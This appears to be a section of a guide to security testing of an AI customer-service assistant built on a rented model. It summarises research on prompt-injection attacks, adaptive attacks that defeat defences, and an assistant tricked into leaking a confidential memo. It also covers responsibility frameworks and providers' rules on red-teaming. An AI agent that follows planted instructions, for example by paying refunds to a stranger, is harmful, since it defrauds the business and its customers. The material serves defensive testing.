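Logs show testers how far a failed attack got. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent handles email, banking, travel bookings and messages while researchers plant instructions in what it reads. The grey-box tool records which tools the agent calls after each attempt and bases new attempts on those that produced new behaviour. It made up to 100 attempts on each of 97 user tasks. With GPT-4.1, it achieved 70.7% of the attacker's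 goals, against 37.7% for a black-box tool the team built for comparison.

The logs account for less than half of that gap. Unlike the black-box tool, the grey-box tool also fitted its attacks to the user's task. Switching off only the feedback from tool calls lowered its score from 70.7% to 59.6%. The drop was larger on the hardest goals, from 43.3% to 21.6%. Those goals tend to take more steps, so their logs contain more information.

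Liang and colleagues got a similar result on the same benchmark, also against GPT-4.1. After 50 rounds of revision, their attacking agent reached 79.2% when it could see the target's responses and tool calls, and 69.1% when it could see only whether each attempt had succeeded. The two versions started at 48.0% and 46.2%, so seeing the responses and tool calls helped with revising attacks rather than with the first try. *AutoDojo* (2026) also tells its attacker only whether each attempt succeeded. A real attacker may not learn even that when the planted text runs in someone else's conversation.

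### What source code and weights add

Source code should help testers find routes they haven't been told about. Liang and colleagues collected 72 known vulnerabilities from 12 open-source agent projects and gave their auditor the code and a running copy, but no information about the flaws. Over three runs, the auditor found and exploited an average of 59.3% of the vulnerabilities. When the attacking agent was told what the flaw was, it exploited 88.0%. In the first run, 20 of the 29 failures happened because the auditor never identified the route.

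This shows which part of the task is difficult, but it doesn't measure how much access to the code helped, because every version of the test included the code. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports a similar result for attacks on web applications, where most AI testers did much better once they knew which addresses were vulnerable.

*MobileCybench* (2026) made a more direct comparison by running AI testers on 13 Android applications with and without the source code. Some testers did better overall with the code, and the rest did equally well without it. Claude Code with Opus 5 succeeded in 32% of configurations either way. With the code, it gained one success where the attacker was remote and lost one where the attacker was a malicious app on the phone. But even without the source code, a tester can take apart the compiled program in an installed app. A customer of the shop assistant has nothing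 comparable, so source code would probably make more difference in testing the assistant.

Access to the model's weights looks less useful. Hofer and colleagues compared two automated attacks on 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. One used the weights to calculate which changes to the planted text would bring the model closer to the desired output. The other only sent text and read the replies. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the attack that used the weights succeeded 24.1% of the time, and the text-only attack succeeded 45.2% of the time. The researchers think the weight-based attack did worse because it is unstable when computing time is limited, so a better weight-based attack could reverse the order.

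The stronger of the two attacks succeeded only about 5% of the time against GPT-5, and attacks developed on the small open models didn't carry over to it. The shop's testers therefore need to test the rented model that the assistant uses, because they can't assume that results from a free model apply to it.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testers also need to know which defences are running. The developers of most of the 12 defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attacker that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead gave adaptive attackers plenty of computing power to propose a text, check its score and revise it.

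Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's own request. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but attacks found by an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. If the shop's testers ran only a standard list of attacks, they could greatly underestimate how often an attack would succeed.

A comparison of attacks on the MELON defence separates the effect of knowing the defence from the effect of persistence, and shows that secrecy helped only a little. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats a tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of planted instructions. It relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run. An attacker who didn't know still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one with full knowledge of the defence.

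The study also included a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of cases, the attackers collectively broke every one despite having limited information about the target, while the automated search broke 69%. Because the 100% is a crowd's combined result, it doesn't show that black-box testing would work as well for a small team. A company that hires two testers can't match that headcount, but giving them inside knowledge is a cheaper way to make up some of the difference than hiring more people. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence.

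The experiments tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort a typical criminal would make. Some of the automated attackers also saw a filter's confidence score, which a customer wouldn't see. All 12 defences depend on how a model responds to text. None was a fixed rule like the shop's check that a refund goes to the account that paid, so the results are no evidence against such rules.

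### When an attack never reaches the agent

When an attack fails, a tester who sees only the chat window can't tell whether the model ignored the planted text or never received it. In the shop, for example, the software might not read words in pictures, or the assistant might never have opened the ticket.

This is the central problem in *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated red-teaming services, which generate attacks and submit them to an application. When such a service finds nothing, the application may be sound or the service may have failed to trigger a weakness. GreyZone tests the services in 46 scenarios across 10 independently developed applications, including a coding agent, an email assistant and an online store. Each scenario has six parts, which the shop could also use to write its own tests.

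| Part of a scenario | What it specifies | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The agent and the tools, services and data around it | A test copy of the assistant with a mock payment service |
| Initial state | The data and the task at the start | One customer, a $40 order, and a ticket waiting for an answer |
| Security policy | What the application must uphold | Refunds go only to the account that paid for the order |
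| Attack objective | The particular violation the attacker wants | A refund to a different account |
| Attacker constraints | The attacker's role, access and number of attempts | A customer who may open 50 tickets with attachments |
| Success check | The evidence that decides the result | The payment records show a new refund to that account |

The success check is independent of the service that made the attack and is based on what the application did. A reply of "I've refunded you" wouldn't count unless money had moved. GreyZone also records execution failures separately from completed attacks that caused no violation.

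Recording where each attack stopped would help the shop. If the attachment text never appears in the logged context window, the test provides no evidence about the model, and the testers need another route. If the text arrives but the model doesn't request a refund, the shop has been relying on the model's judgement, which could change with the next version. If the model requests the refund and the payment code rejects it, the control works for that call. Testers can't tell these cases apart without logs, which is a strong argument against a purely black-box test.

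GreyZone has so far reported two case studies, both with one service, Promptfoo. In the first, Promptfoo sent a coding agent ten messages designed to extract a secret key, and none of the replies contained it. In the second, an office assistant refused to share a confidential memo in the first round, accepted a false claim of approval in the fourth, and disclosed the memo's protected details in the fifth. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have recorded a pass. One run of each case can't show how often such services miss a weakness, and the benchmark has not yet compared the four services it supports.

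### Realism against inside access

The case for black-box testing is that it shows what an outsider encounters. Testers have to get past the login, filters and request limits, and the shop can see whether its staff notice the attack. Nobody can dismiss a finding by saying the testers had read the code. The shop also doesn't have to show its source code to another company.

One argument for inside access is that it saves time. The testing firm usd AG, in *Pentest of AI/LLM Systems* (2026), calls a purely black-box approach "particularly inefficient" because models behave unpredictably, and prefers to analyse the architecture with the client first. usd AG sells such analysis, so it has an interest in recommending it, but the experiments on finding routes support its view. The firm also repeats each attack and reports both how often it works and how likely it is to work at least once in several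 tries. The second figure matters more when the attacker is a refund fraudster, who can keep opening tickets.

Inside access also lets testers run the scripted test of tool calls described earlier. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends sending crafted calls straight to the layer that is supposed to authorize them. Suppose the shop's payment code lacks a destination check, and the model requests a forbidden refund in only 0.5% of attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail to expose the flaw is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, whereas a single forbidden refund call sent directly to the payment code would expose it.

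OWASP gives the same advice for retrieval. Testers should query the document index directly with different users' credentials and compare the results with what each user may read. If the index returns a passage the user may not read, the application fails the test even if the model doesn't use the passage, because it has already left protected storage. The shop's help articles are open to all customers, so this test would matter mainly if someone had put staff notes in the same index.

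Direct tests don't show whether an attacker can reach the flaw. To check this, OWASP asks testers to submit attacks through the application's own interface, with the production filters in place, and to add planted documents to the index through the application's real indexing process. It also asks them to report whatever they left untested. Much of the realism in a black-box test comes from the route an attack takes, and testers can follow that route just as well after reading the code.

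### Access for the shop assistant

The shop should give its testers white-box access to the application and accept black-box access to the model. The testers would get the source code, configuration, system prompt, tool definitions and logs, plus at least two customer accounts and a staff account that can edit help articles. They would use a test copy with its own credentials, so the shop wouldn't have to hand over the live service credential. They would attack as a customer, through the chat window and the ticket form, to show what an outsider could do.

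With black-box access, the testers could ask for another customer's record and get a refusal, but they couldn't tell whether the account system had blocked the lookup or the model hadn't attempted it. In the second case, any fault in the account system's access controls would remain, and a change of model could expose it.

Grey-box access would settle that question for every call the model made during the test, but it would reveal less about code that no call reached. For example, a refund limit might work for ordinary amounts but accept a malformed one, or the running total might reset when the server restarts. Testers would also have trouble seeing which packages can read the service credential. If the shop can't afford code review, grey-box access with direct calls to the three tools would be the next best choice.

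Not having the weights matters less, judging by the results of the attack that used them. The testers also can't see text or filters that the provider adds on its own servers, so they have to run their attacks on the live model, within the provider's terms.

One tester could spend the first day with only a customer account, before reading anything. This would give the shop some evidence of what a newcomer can find. It has to come first because a tester who has read the source code can no longer test as a newcomer.

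## Who is responsible for each layer when the model is rented

When testers find a fault in the shop's AI assistant, the shop may not be able to fix it. The model provider keeps the weights and runs some of the filters, and the shop can't change either. Suppliers and industry groups publish shared responsibility models, which divide a product's security work between the supplier and its customers. Contracts also divide this work, and they are legally binding. These documents are evidence of who has taken on a task, but they don't show that anyone does it well. A shared responsibility model also doesn't bind a supplier that never adopted it.

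### Four ways to get a model

The shop calls its model through the model developer's API. It could instead use a cloud service such as AWS Bedrock, which offers models from other companies. It could also download an open model's weights and run the model itself, or buy a finished assistant as a service and connect it to the shop's tickets and orders.

The table shows who can normally change each part. Products differ, so assessors have to check it against the contract and the product's settings.

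| Part | Model maker's API | Model served by a cloud company | Downloaded weights | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Maker | Maker; the cloud company chooses which versions to offer | Shop, for its own copy | Vendor or its model supplier |
| Safety training | Maker | Maker | Maker, though the shop can add to it or weaken it by further training | Vendor or its model supplier |
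| Filters | Maker, plus any the shop adds | Cloud company, plus any the shop adds | Shop | Vendor, perhaps with settings for the shop |
| System prompt | Shop, though the maker may add text | Shop | Shop | Vendor, perhaps with additions from the shop |
| Retrieval data | Shop | Shop | Shop | Shop supplies it; the vendor's software selects from it |
| Tool permissions | Shop | Shop | Shop | Vendor decides what is possible; the shop chooses what to connect |
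| Credentials | Shop | Shop, through the cloud company's identity system | Shop | Shop issues them; the vendor stores them |
| Logs | Shop for its own calls, maker for its servers | Shop and cloud company | Shop | Vendor, which decides what the shop can see |
| Hosting of the model | Maker | Cloud company | Shop, on its own or rented computers | Vendor or its suppliers |

Unless it buys a finished assistant, the shop controls the tool permissions, the credentials and nearly all the text around the customer's message. Moving from the maker's API to a cloud company would therefore leave most of the assessors' work unchanged, but it would add a second set of terms. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* advises owners to check both the cloud service's terms and the model maker's. Buying a finished assistant changes nearly everything, and it puts the shop in the same position as Drift's customers,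 whose tokens were on a vendor's servers when an intruder broke in.

### How the published models divide the work

Microsoft divides an AI application into three layers. The platform layer runs the model, the application layer assembles the text the model receives and connects the model to plugins and data, and the usage layer covers how people use the result. Responsibility generally falls to whoever performs a layer's tasks. Microsoft's *AI security and Zero Trust* applies this to three kinds of customer. A customer that builds its own model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, secures the model, the data and the application. A customer that builds on Azure's AI services secures its own application and its use. A customer that buys Copilot, Microsoft's finished assistant, still manages its use and secures the data.

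Microsoft, which sells finished products, recommends starting with them because they leave the customer with the least to secure. The drawback is that customers must rely on the vendor to fix flaws, as companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot did with EchoLeak.

AWS has two matrices that sort applications into categories rather than divide tasks between companies. Both call each category a "scope", which is unrelated to the scope of a test. The older matrix has five scopes based on how much of the model and its data an organization owns, from an employee using a public chat site to a company training its own model. An application built on someone else's model is Scope 3. AWS's example, a support chatbot that retrieves company data and calls Claude through Bedrock, is very close to the shop assistant.

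AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* has four scopes based on how freely an agent acts, from an agent that can only read to one that starts its own tasks. The shop assistant acts without approval once a customer has written to it, so it is also Scope 3 here, by coincidence. If staff approved every refund and email, it would drop to Scope 2 in the agentic matrix but stay in Scope 3 in the other matrix.

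Neither matrix sets out what AWS will do. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, notes that AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI by May. The ownership matrix also has no obvious place for an organization that downloads an open model and runs it unmodified. Scope 3 assumes an API, Scope 4 assumes that the organization has fine-tuned the model, and Scope 5 assumes that it trained one from scratch. An organization running an unmodified open model would still have to secure the hosting itself.

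The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* is more detailed because it covers individual security controls. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* counts 243 controls in 18 domains, with columns that mark some as the model provider's responsibility and others as shared. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* names four kinds of owner: cloud providers, model providers, application providers and "orchestrated service providers", which offer platforms for connecting and governing models. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) also lists the AI customer.

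One company can hold several of these roles. The shop is an application provider, but it also wrote the code that connects the model to the tools, so it may have to take on controls that the matrix would assign to a separate platform company. The alliance also has a self-assessment questionnaire that suppliers can complete and submit to its registry. A completed questionnaire is useful in contract talks, but it can't replace a test because it is the supplier's own description of itself.

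### Where the assignments conflict or run out

CoSAI names the most parties. For each task, it distinguishes the accountable party, which answers for the result, from the responsible party, which does the work. Its assignments don't always match the others'.

| Task | Microsoft | AWS | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering what enters and leaves the model | The platform's operator builds one safety system and the application's builder another | The application owner, with AWS's guardrails as an option | The model provider is accountable; the organization using the application does the work |
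| Checking tool calls | The application's builder | The organization that deploys the agent | The framework provider, with the application developer in support |
| Fine-tuning | Whoever performs the platform's tasks | The organization that fine-tunes | The model provider is accountable; the application developer does the work |

Suppose the shop fine-tuned its model on old support tickets, and this made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection. Under AWS's matrix, the shop has made a new model and must secure it. Under CoSAI's table, the original model provider would still be accountable, though it would probably dispute this. A contract that covers fine-tuning should settle who is responsible before the work starts.

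CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, but it leaves some work without an owner. Its table of prompts assigns responsibility for the user's input, the system prompt, retrieved documents and the prompts used to call tools. It has no row for tool results, so nobody is accountable for text that a delivery-tracking server returns. Its list of duties for tool access includes testing the application against known attacks, which is the subject of a penetration test, but this entry names no responsible party, unlike those around it.

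Elsewhere, CoSAI assigns the same responsibility to two parties. For an assistant bought as a service, the vendor's developers are accountable for retrieved documents, but the customer is responsible for data governance. If someone planted instructions in a help article, the shop and the vendor could each cite a table that assigns responsibility to the other.

### Following a refund to the party that can fix it

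Suppose the testers plant an instruction in a ticket's attachment, and the test system's payment records then show a $500 refund to a stranger. The logs show that the instruction reached the model, the model requested the refund, and the refund code paid it without comparing account numbers.

CoSAI works through a similar case, in which prompt injection makes a customer chatbot expose personal data from a database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud company is responsible for isolating its customers' processes from one another. The application developer is responsible for input validation and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot from reaching the data. The organization that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data and responding to the incident. At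 the shop, the developer and the deploying organization are the same company.

This gives everyone a share of the blame, but the shop needs to know who can stop the payments. Let *q* be the chance that a planted instruction makes the model request a forbidden refund, and let *c* be the chance that the software pays once the model has asked. Then the chance that one attempt succeeds is

*P*(loss) = *q* × *c*.

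The model provider can lower *q* through training and filters but can't guarantee that it reaches zero. It also can't check the destination, because it doesn't have the shop's order records. The shop's developers can bring *c* to zero for this attack by comparing two account numbers, so the finding should go to whoever maintains the refund function. The shop can also send the attachment to the model provider, which might use it to improve the model, but the fix shouldn't wait for a reply.

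The frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited do not make this check by default. CoSAI nonetheless gives framework providers the main responsibility for safety controls around tool calls and application developers only a supporting one, so the developers could argue that their framework should have made the check. But a shop that accepted CoSAI's division and did nothing more could have ended up with no check.

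The route is the same whether the shop rents the model from a cloud company or runs downloaded weights, because the shop's own code still makes the payment. If the shop uses a finished assistant that calls the shop's payment system, the shop can put the check there. If the vendor's software pays the refund itself, only the vendor can add the check. Until it does, the shop's best option is to disconnect the refund function or revoke its credential.

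Other people would be responsible for other versions of the finding. If the customer had used a persuasive letter to get an undeserved refund on the right card, comparing account numbers would not have helped. The manager who owns the refund policy would have to decide whether a person should review such cases.

The party that pays for a fault may not be the one that can fix it. CoSAI cites an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares. If the shop's AI assistant promised a refund that the policy didn't allow, the customer would likewise complain to the shop, regardless of who had trained the model.

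### Whether a reputable provider is enough

A shop that rents its model from a good provider can reasonably leave the weights and the provider's servers off the list of targets. A large provider can test its model far more thoroughly than the shop could, and the shop's testers couldn't change the weights whatever they found. Attacking the servers would require the provider's permission and would reveal little that the shop could act on.

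The assessment should still cover what the model does inside the shop assistant, because no provider has tested the model with this shop's refund tool, system prompt and tickets. The provider tested it with its own tools and scenarios, and even those results can vary a good deal by task, as the coding tests of Opus 5 suggest.

Some faults also do not depend on the quality of the model. AWS points out that foundation models do not apply access controls to the data they receive, so the application has to restrict the data before it enters the context window. If the account system returns a stranger's record, a better model may be less likely to repeat it to the customer, but the shop has already lost control of who can read it. The provider's reputation is a reason to expect a low *q* in the formula, but it gives no information about *c*, which is 1 if the refund code pays whatever the model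 requests.

The shop can ask its suppliers for documents instead of relying on their reputation. For a model provider, CoSAI's minimum includes red-team results (reports of attacks on the model), documentation of the training data, and a model card, which describes the model's intended use, test results and limits. For a cloud company, it includes a summary of penetration tests, commitments on incident response, and a SOC 2 Type II report, which is an outside auditor's examination of the company's controls over a period of time. These documents can save the shop from repeating its suppliers' work. But a clean SOC 2 report covers how the cloud company runs its service and doesn't show whether an attachment can trigger a refund.

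### When the provider updates or retires the model

An assessment describes an application with the model it used at the time. If the shop runs downloaded weights, the model and its weaknesses stay the same until the shop replaces the model. A provider that serves the model through an API can release a new version, stop serving the old one, or change the filters around it. The vendor of a finished assistant might switch models while its customers notice at most a change in tone.

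A new model can raise or lower *q*, but it does not change the shop's own checks, so the part of a finished assessment that covers those checks remains valid.

| Result of the assessment | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| The payment code rejects a scripted refund to a stranger | Still valid |
| A copied service credential opens any account | Still valid, and still a problem |
| Attachment text enters the context window | Still valid, though the provider may now add different text of its own |
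| Planted instructions led to no refund requests in 300 attempts | No longer valid |
| The assistant declined to look up other customers' orders | No longer valid, unless the account system would have blocked the lookup |

When the provider changes the model, results that depended on the model's judgement expire. An assessment that consists mostly of conversations in the chat window could lose nearly all its value overnight, while one based on direct tests of the tools would lose much less.

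The shop can repeat the expired tests, but it needs enough attempts. If *n* independent attempts produce no forbidden request, the highest rate of forbidden requests still plausible at 95% confidence is the *q* that solves (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05. That is about 6% for 50 attempts and about 1% for 300. This limit applies only to the attacks that the testers repeat. They will have adjusted those attacks to the old model, and the attacks may not work as well on a new one. Replaying them could therefore make the new model look safer than it is, so the testers should also write some new attacks.

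CoSAI makes model providers responsible for publishing versions and documenting changes. This helps only if someone at the company renting the model reads the notices and knows which tests to repeat. The test report can make that easier by recording the exact model version, the filter settings and the test date, and by marking the results that depend on the model.

Suppliers can also retire the platform around a model. Microsoft will retire the classic version of its Foundry agent service on March 31, 2027. An assessment of an agent on that version, finished in February 2027, would describe a service due to close within weeks. Moving the agent to the replacement could affect more than switching models would, because the platform may also handle the agent's identity and permissions. Both *q* and *c* could change, and the assessors would have to revisit the system map.

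AWS advises owners to plan for the model becoming unavailable, and one way to do that is to switch automatically to another provider's model. That backup is then part of the application, even if it runs for only an hour a year. An attacker could wait for an outage and then attack the application while it runs on the backup, which the shop may never have tested.

### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the AI Act will determine part of this division for some applications. It sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, which include uses listed in its Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI safety components in products covered by the laws in its Annex I. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, which may not be the company that made the model.

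AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current text of the article on responsibilities along the supply chain. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the obligations that brings, if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

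A refund assistant is unlikely to be high-risk. But suppose a shop bought a finished customer service assistant and used it to rank job applicants, which Annex III covers. The shop would replace the vendor as the provider of that system. The vendor would still have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the shop targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The vendor has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so the shop should check for that restriction before signing.

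The provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies parts for it must also have a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees parts of the Act, may publish voluntary contract terms for some of these agreements. The article also protects trade secrets, so a supplier will probably resist giving an assessor everything they want to see.

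The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, strengthened both duties. The list of supplies that need a written agreement now explicitly includes AI models, and companies that break either duty can be fined. The regulation also delayed Article 25, which will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026, and to Annex I systems from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls the delay the most significant change for most businesses. For now, an assessor who needs technical access from a supplier has to rely on the contract.

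Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An owner that later replaces the model in such a system will have to consider whether that counts as a significant change.

The duty to make a written agreement doesn't apply to suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. The maker of a free and open-source agent framework would therefore be exempt, even though CoSAI gives that party the main responsibility for controlling tool calls. A company that releases a general-purpose model's weights, however, could owe an agreement to everyone who builds a high-risk system on them, including people it has never heard from. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply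 chains are often more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. Downloaded weights are a good example, because it is hard to see how supplier and builder would reach a written agreement unless the licence itself can serve as one.

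## Permission to test an application built on another company's model

The shop owns its refund code and can let anyone attack it, but it can't give the same permission for the model it rents, because its contract with the provider limits what the shop and its testers may send to the model.

A single planted attachment passes through the cloud company's computers, the model provider's systems and perhaps an outside payment service. The shop's letter of consent covers the ticket form, the code that assembles the context window and the refund function. The other companies have their own terms, which a testing firm with only the shop's consent could unknowingly breach.

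Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who use its Claude models through a cloud company and end users of products that contain Claude. If the shop's chat window runs on Claude, a tester who types into it must follow the policy, even without an Anthropic account.

### What the current terms allow

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. The policy's section on platform abuse prohibits users from intentionally bypassing guardrails in Anthropic's products without prior authorization, such as by jailbreaking or prompt injection. Its section on computer systems permits security research on systems that the user owns or operates, or whose owner has authorized the work.

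The two rules are consistent if one applies when Claude is the tester's tool and the other when Claude is the target. Someone who uses Claude to look for bugs in the shop's refund code needs the shop's authorization, and someone who attacks Claude needs Anthropic's. A prompt injection test of the shop assistant doesn't fit neatly into either case, because the tester attacks the shop's application through Claude. The permission for security research doesn't resolve this, because it explicitly covers only the section on computer systems, and the ban on injection is in the other section.

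OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, bar "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" without defining either. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement, the contract for business customers, also forbids bypassing safety mitigations. The shop should read the version it accepted, which may be newer. Yet *Safety best practices*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, recommends much the same activity, advising developers to red-team their applications and check whether prompt injection can redirect them.

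OpenAI's *Red teaming* directs developers to Promptfoo, the service in GreyZone's two case studies, and offers large customers a managed alternative. Customers of the managed service may submit only what they own or have express authorization to test. They also need OpenAI's written permission before using the service to look for flaws in open-source or other third-party code. If the shop had built its assistant on an open-source framework, it would have to leave the framework out of the test or get that permission first.

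Microsoft is the most permissive. Its rules for testing its online services encourage attempts to break out of AI system boundaries, including by bypassing the restrictions in a system prompt. Testers must stay within their own tenant (their organization's separate area of a Microsoft cloud service) or within assets they have explicit authorization to test. They may not extract training data or model weights, and once they have proved that a vulnerability exists in Microsoft's services, they may not exploit it further.

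By contrast, OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* requires prior approval for any prompt injection or jailbreaking test, on applications as well as models. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one service, and it says most model and provider terms don't support red-teaming. Approval generally takes five business days, and OpenRouter may refuse it. Customers who test without approval risk losing access to a provider or to the whole platform.

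The large cloud companies generally let customers test their own resources without prior approval. Microsoft has required no pre-approval for penetration tests on Azure since June 2017, although an outside testing firm needs explicit written authorization from the owner of the resources. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* requires no notice, provided that the tests affect only the customer's own projects. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* allows tests without approval on a list of services, so the shop has to check that every AWS service it uses is on the list. Connect Customer, a contact-centre service, is not on the list, and AWS supports no customer security tests of it. If the assistant passed difficult cases to staff through that service, the testers would have to stop at the handover.

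AWS's *Prompt injection security* makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection and tells them to test their applications for it regularly. AWS also suggests using tools such as Promptfoo to try injection and jailbreaking on agents. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars content that helps people circumvent safety filters, but Google may make exceptions, such as for scientific work.

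A cloud company's encouragement to test an application doesn't replace the model maker's permission. Google explains in its account of abuse monitoring that it applies Anthropic's terms to Claude models on its cloud. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for breaches of AWS's policies and those of other model providers.

| Company | Version | Main restriction on an injection test | What the company permits or recommends |
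|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November 12, 2026 | No bypassing guardrails without prior authorization | Security research on systems whose owner has authorized it |
| OpenAI | November 20, 2026 | No "unsolicited safety testing" or circumventing safeguards | Red-teaming one's own application |
| Microsoft | Undated | No use of a flaw in Microsoft's services beyond a first proof | Breaking AI boundaries in one's own tenant |
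| OpenRouter | Undated | No red-teaming without prior approval | Approved tests |
| AWS | Undated | Model makers' policies also apply | Regular tests for prompt injection |
| Google | December 17, 2024 | No circumventing safety filters | Exceptions at Google's discretion |

### Whether an injection test bypasses a guardrail

Suppose a tester plants an instruction to refund $500 to a stranger's account, in a test copy of a shop's application that uses a mock payment service. The tester is trying to make the application request a refund that the shop's policy forbids, not produce weapon recipes or hateful text. Whether this breaks the model provider's rules depends on whether the tester has bypassed the provider's guardrail or the shop's.

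On the permissive reading, the guardrail is the shop's, because the shop decided that refunds go to the account that paid, and Anthropic's ban concerns guardrails within Anthropic's products. Anthropic also mentions prompt injection as a way of instructing the model to produce harmful outputs, and a request for imaginary money harms nobody. Google's wording supports the same reading, since its example of circumvention is manipulating a model to contravene Google's policies, and a misdirected refund contravenes only the shop's policy.

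On the strict reading, the guardrail is the provider's protection against planted instructions, such as the model's training and Anthropic's probes. A tester whose injection succeeds has deliberately bypassed these safeguards, whatever the planted instructions were. A request to pay a thief could also count as a harmful output, because the model has no information showing that the money is imaginary. OpenRouter's rules amount to the strict reading, since they cover prompt injection tests of applications whatever the tester's goal. But OpenRouter didn't write the model makers' terms, and as an intermediary it has good reason to be cautious about them.

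Microsoft's rules settle the question for its own services. OpenAI comes close to settling it, because its guide specifically recommends testing one's own application for prompt injection, and it would be odd for OpenAI to then call that test "unsolicited". But advice in a developer guide is weaker than a contract term, and the guide doesn't permit seeking output that OpenAI prohibits. AWS also recommends the test, but it can't waive Anthropic's rules.

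Anthropic's policy does not settle the question for Claude. The permissive reading fits the policy as a whole better, because Anthropic holds developers responsible for the actions their agents take through tools, and a developer can hardly meet that responsibility without checking how the agent responds to planted instructions. But the strict reading is closer to the wording of the ban, and Anthropic decides whether to suspend the account. The shop should therefore ask for written authorization, which takes an email and some waiting.

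Much of the test plan can go ahead before the question of the model provider's permission is settled. The scripted tests of tool calls send no text to the provider, so they don't need its permission. The test with a copied service credential doesn't need it either.

### Flagged prompts and suspended accounts

An automated classifier can flag a test even when the tester has written permission. If a classifier has an independent 1% chance of flagging each injection attempt, the chance of at least one flag in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The true rate could be much higher or lower, since Microsoft reports only that Azure's abuse detection occasionally flags legitimate tests.

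Flagged text may also stay with another company for weeks, and people there may read it.

| Service | What the cloud company stores | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on AWS Bedrock | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS staff, if a classifier flags it |
| Most OpenAI models on AWS Bedrock | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS describes automated checks only |
| Most of Google's own models on its cloud | Suspicious prompts, for up to 90 days | Authorized Google staff |
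| Claude Fable and Mythos, and GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, on Google's cloud | All prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Authorized Google staff, if a classifier flags them |

Some customers can get exemptions. For example, if a customer has a Google Cloud Master Agreement, Google doesn't log their prompts to most of its own models for this purpose by default.

Data-sharing arrangements can change within months. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that Bedrock customers could use Fable 5 only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where they would be kept for 30 days and subject to human review. AWS published instructions for turning on this sharing, but now describes that mode as "legacy". It keeps the retained data itself and doesn't share it with model makers. On Google's cloud, customers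 who use Fable 5 must still agree to share the data with Anthropic. The shop should therefore check who can read its prompts shortly before the test, and use invented customer records in the test copy.

OpenRouter warns that some classifiers run while a prompt is in memory, so they can flag it even when data retention is off.

A flagged test can lead to anything from a query to the loss of the account. Anthropic may warn a user or throttle, suspend or terminate access, although it doesn't treat a blocked output as proof of a violation. AWS emails its questions to the address on the customer's account and may suspend access if nobody answers. That address could belong to someone in the finance department who ignores technical mail, so someone who knows about the test should watch the inbox. Google may suspend a customer's other cloud services along with the model, which would do more harm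 to a shop that hosts its whole website there. Microsoft advises customers to reply with the written authorization and a description of the work if Azure flags a test.

Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI tries to notify a customer before a suspension but may suspend without notice where reasonably necessary. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through its application. The agreement normally protects each side from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but the customer loses that protection if it breaks the rule against bypassing safety mitigations. An overall cap equal to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months would still limit most claims.

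These terms set out what the companies may do to a tester, but not how often a company has suspended an application owner for testing the owner's own product.

### A separate test account

If the testers use the same provider account as the live assistant, a suspension would leave the shop's customers without answers. A separate account, with its own API key and spending limit, reduces that risk. Microsoft encourages test accounts and trial tenants for this kind of testing. The test account should use the same model version and filter settings as the live one, or the results may not apply to the live assistant.

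The separation helps only if the provider also recognizes it. OpenAI warns that an entire organization can lose access after repeated violations, so a second key under the same organization may offer little protection. The shop should ask its provider what a suspension would cover.

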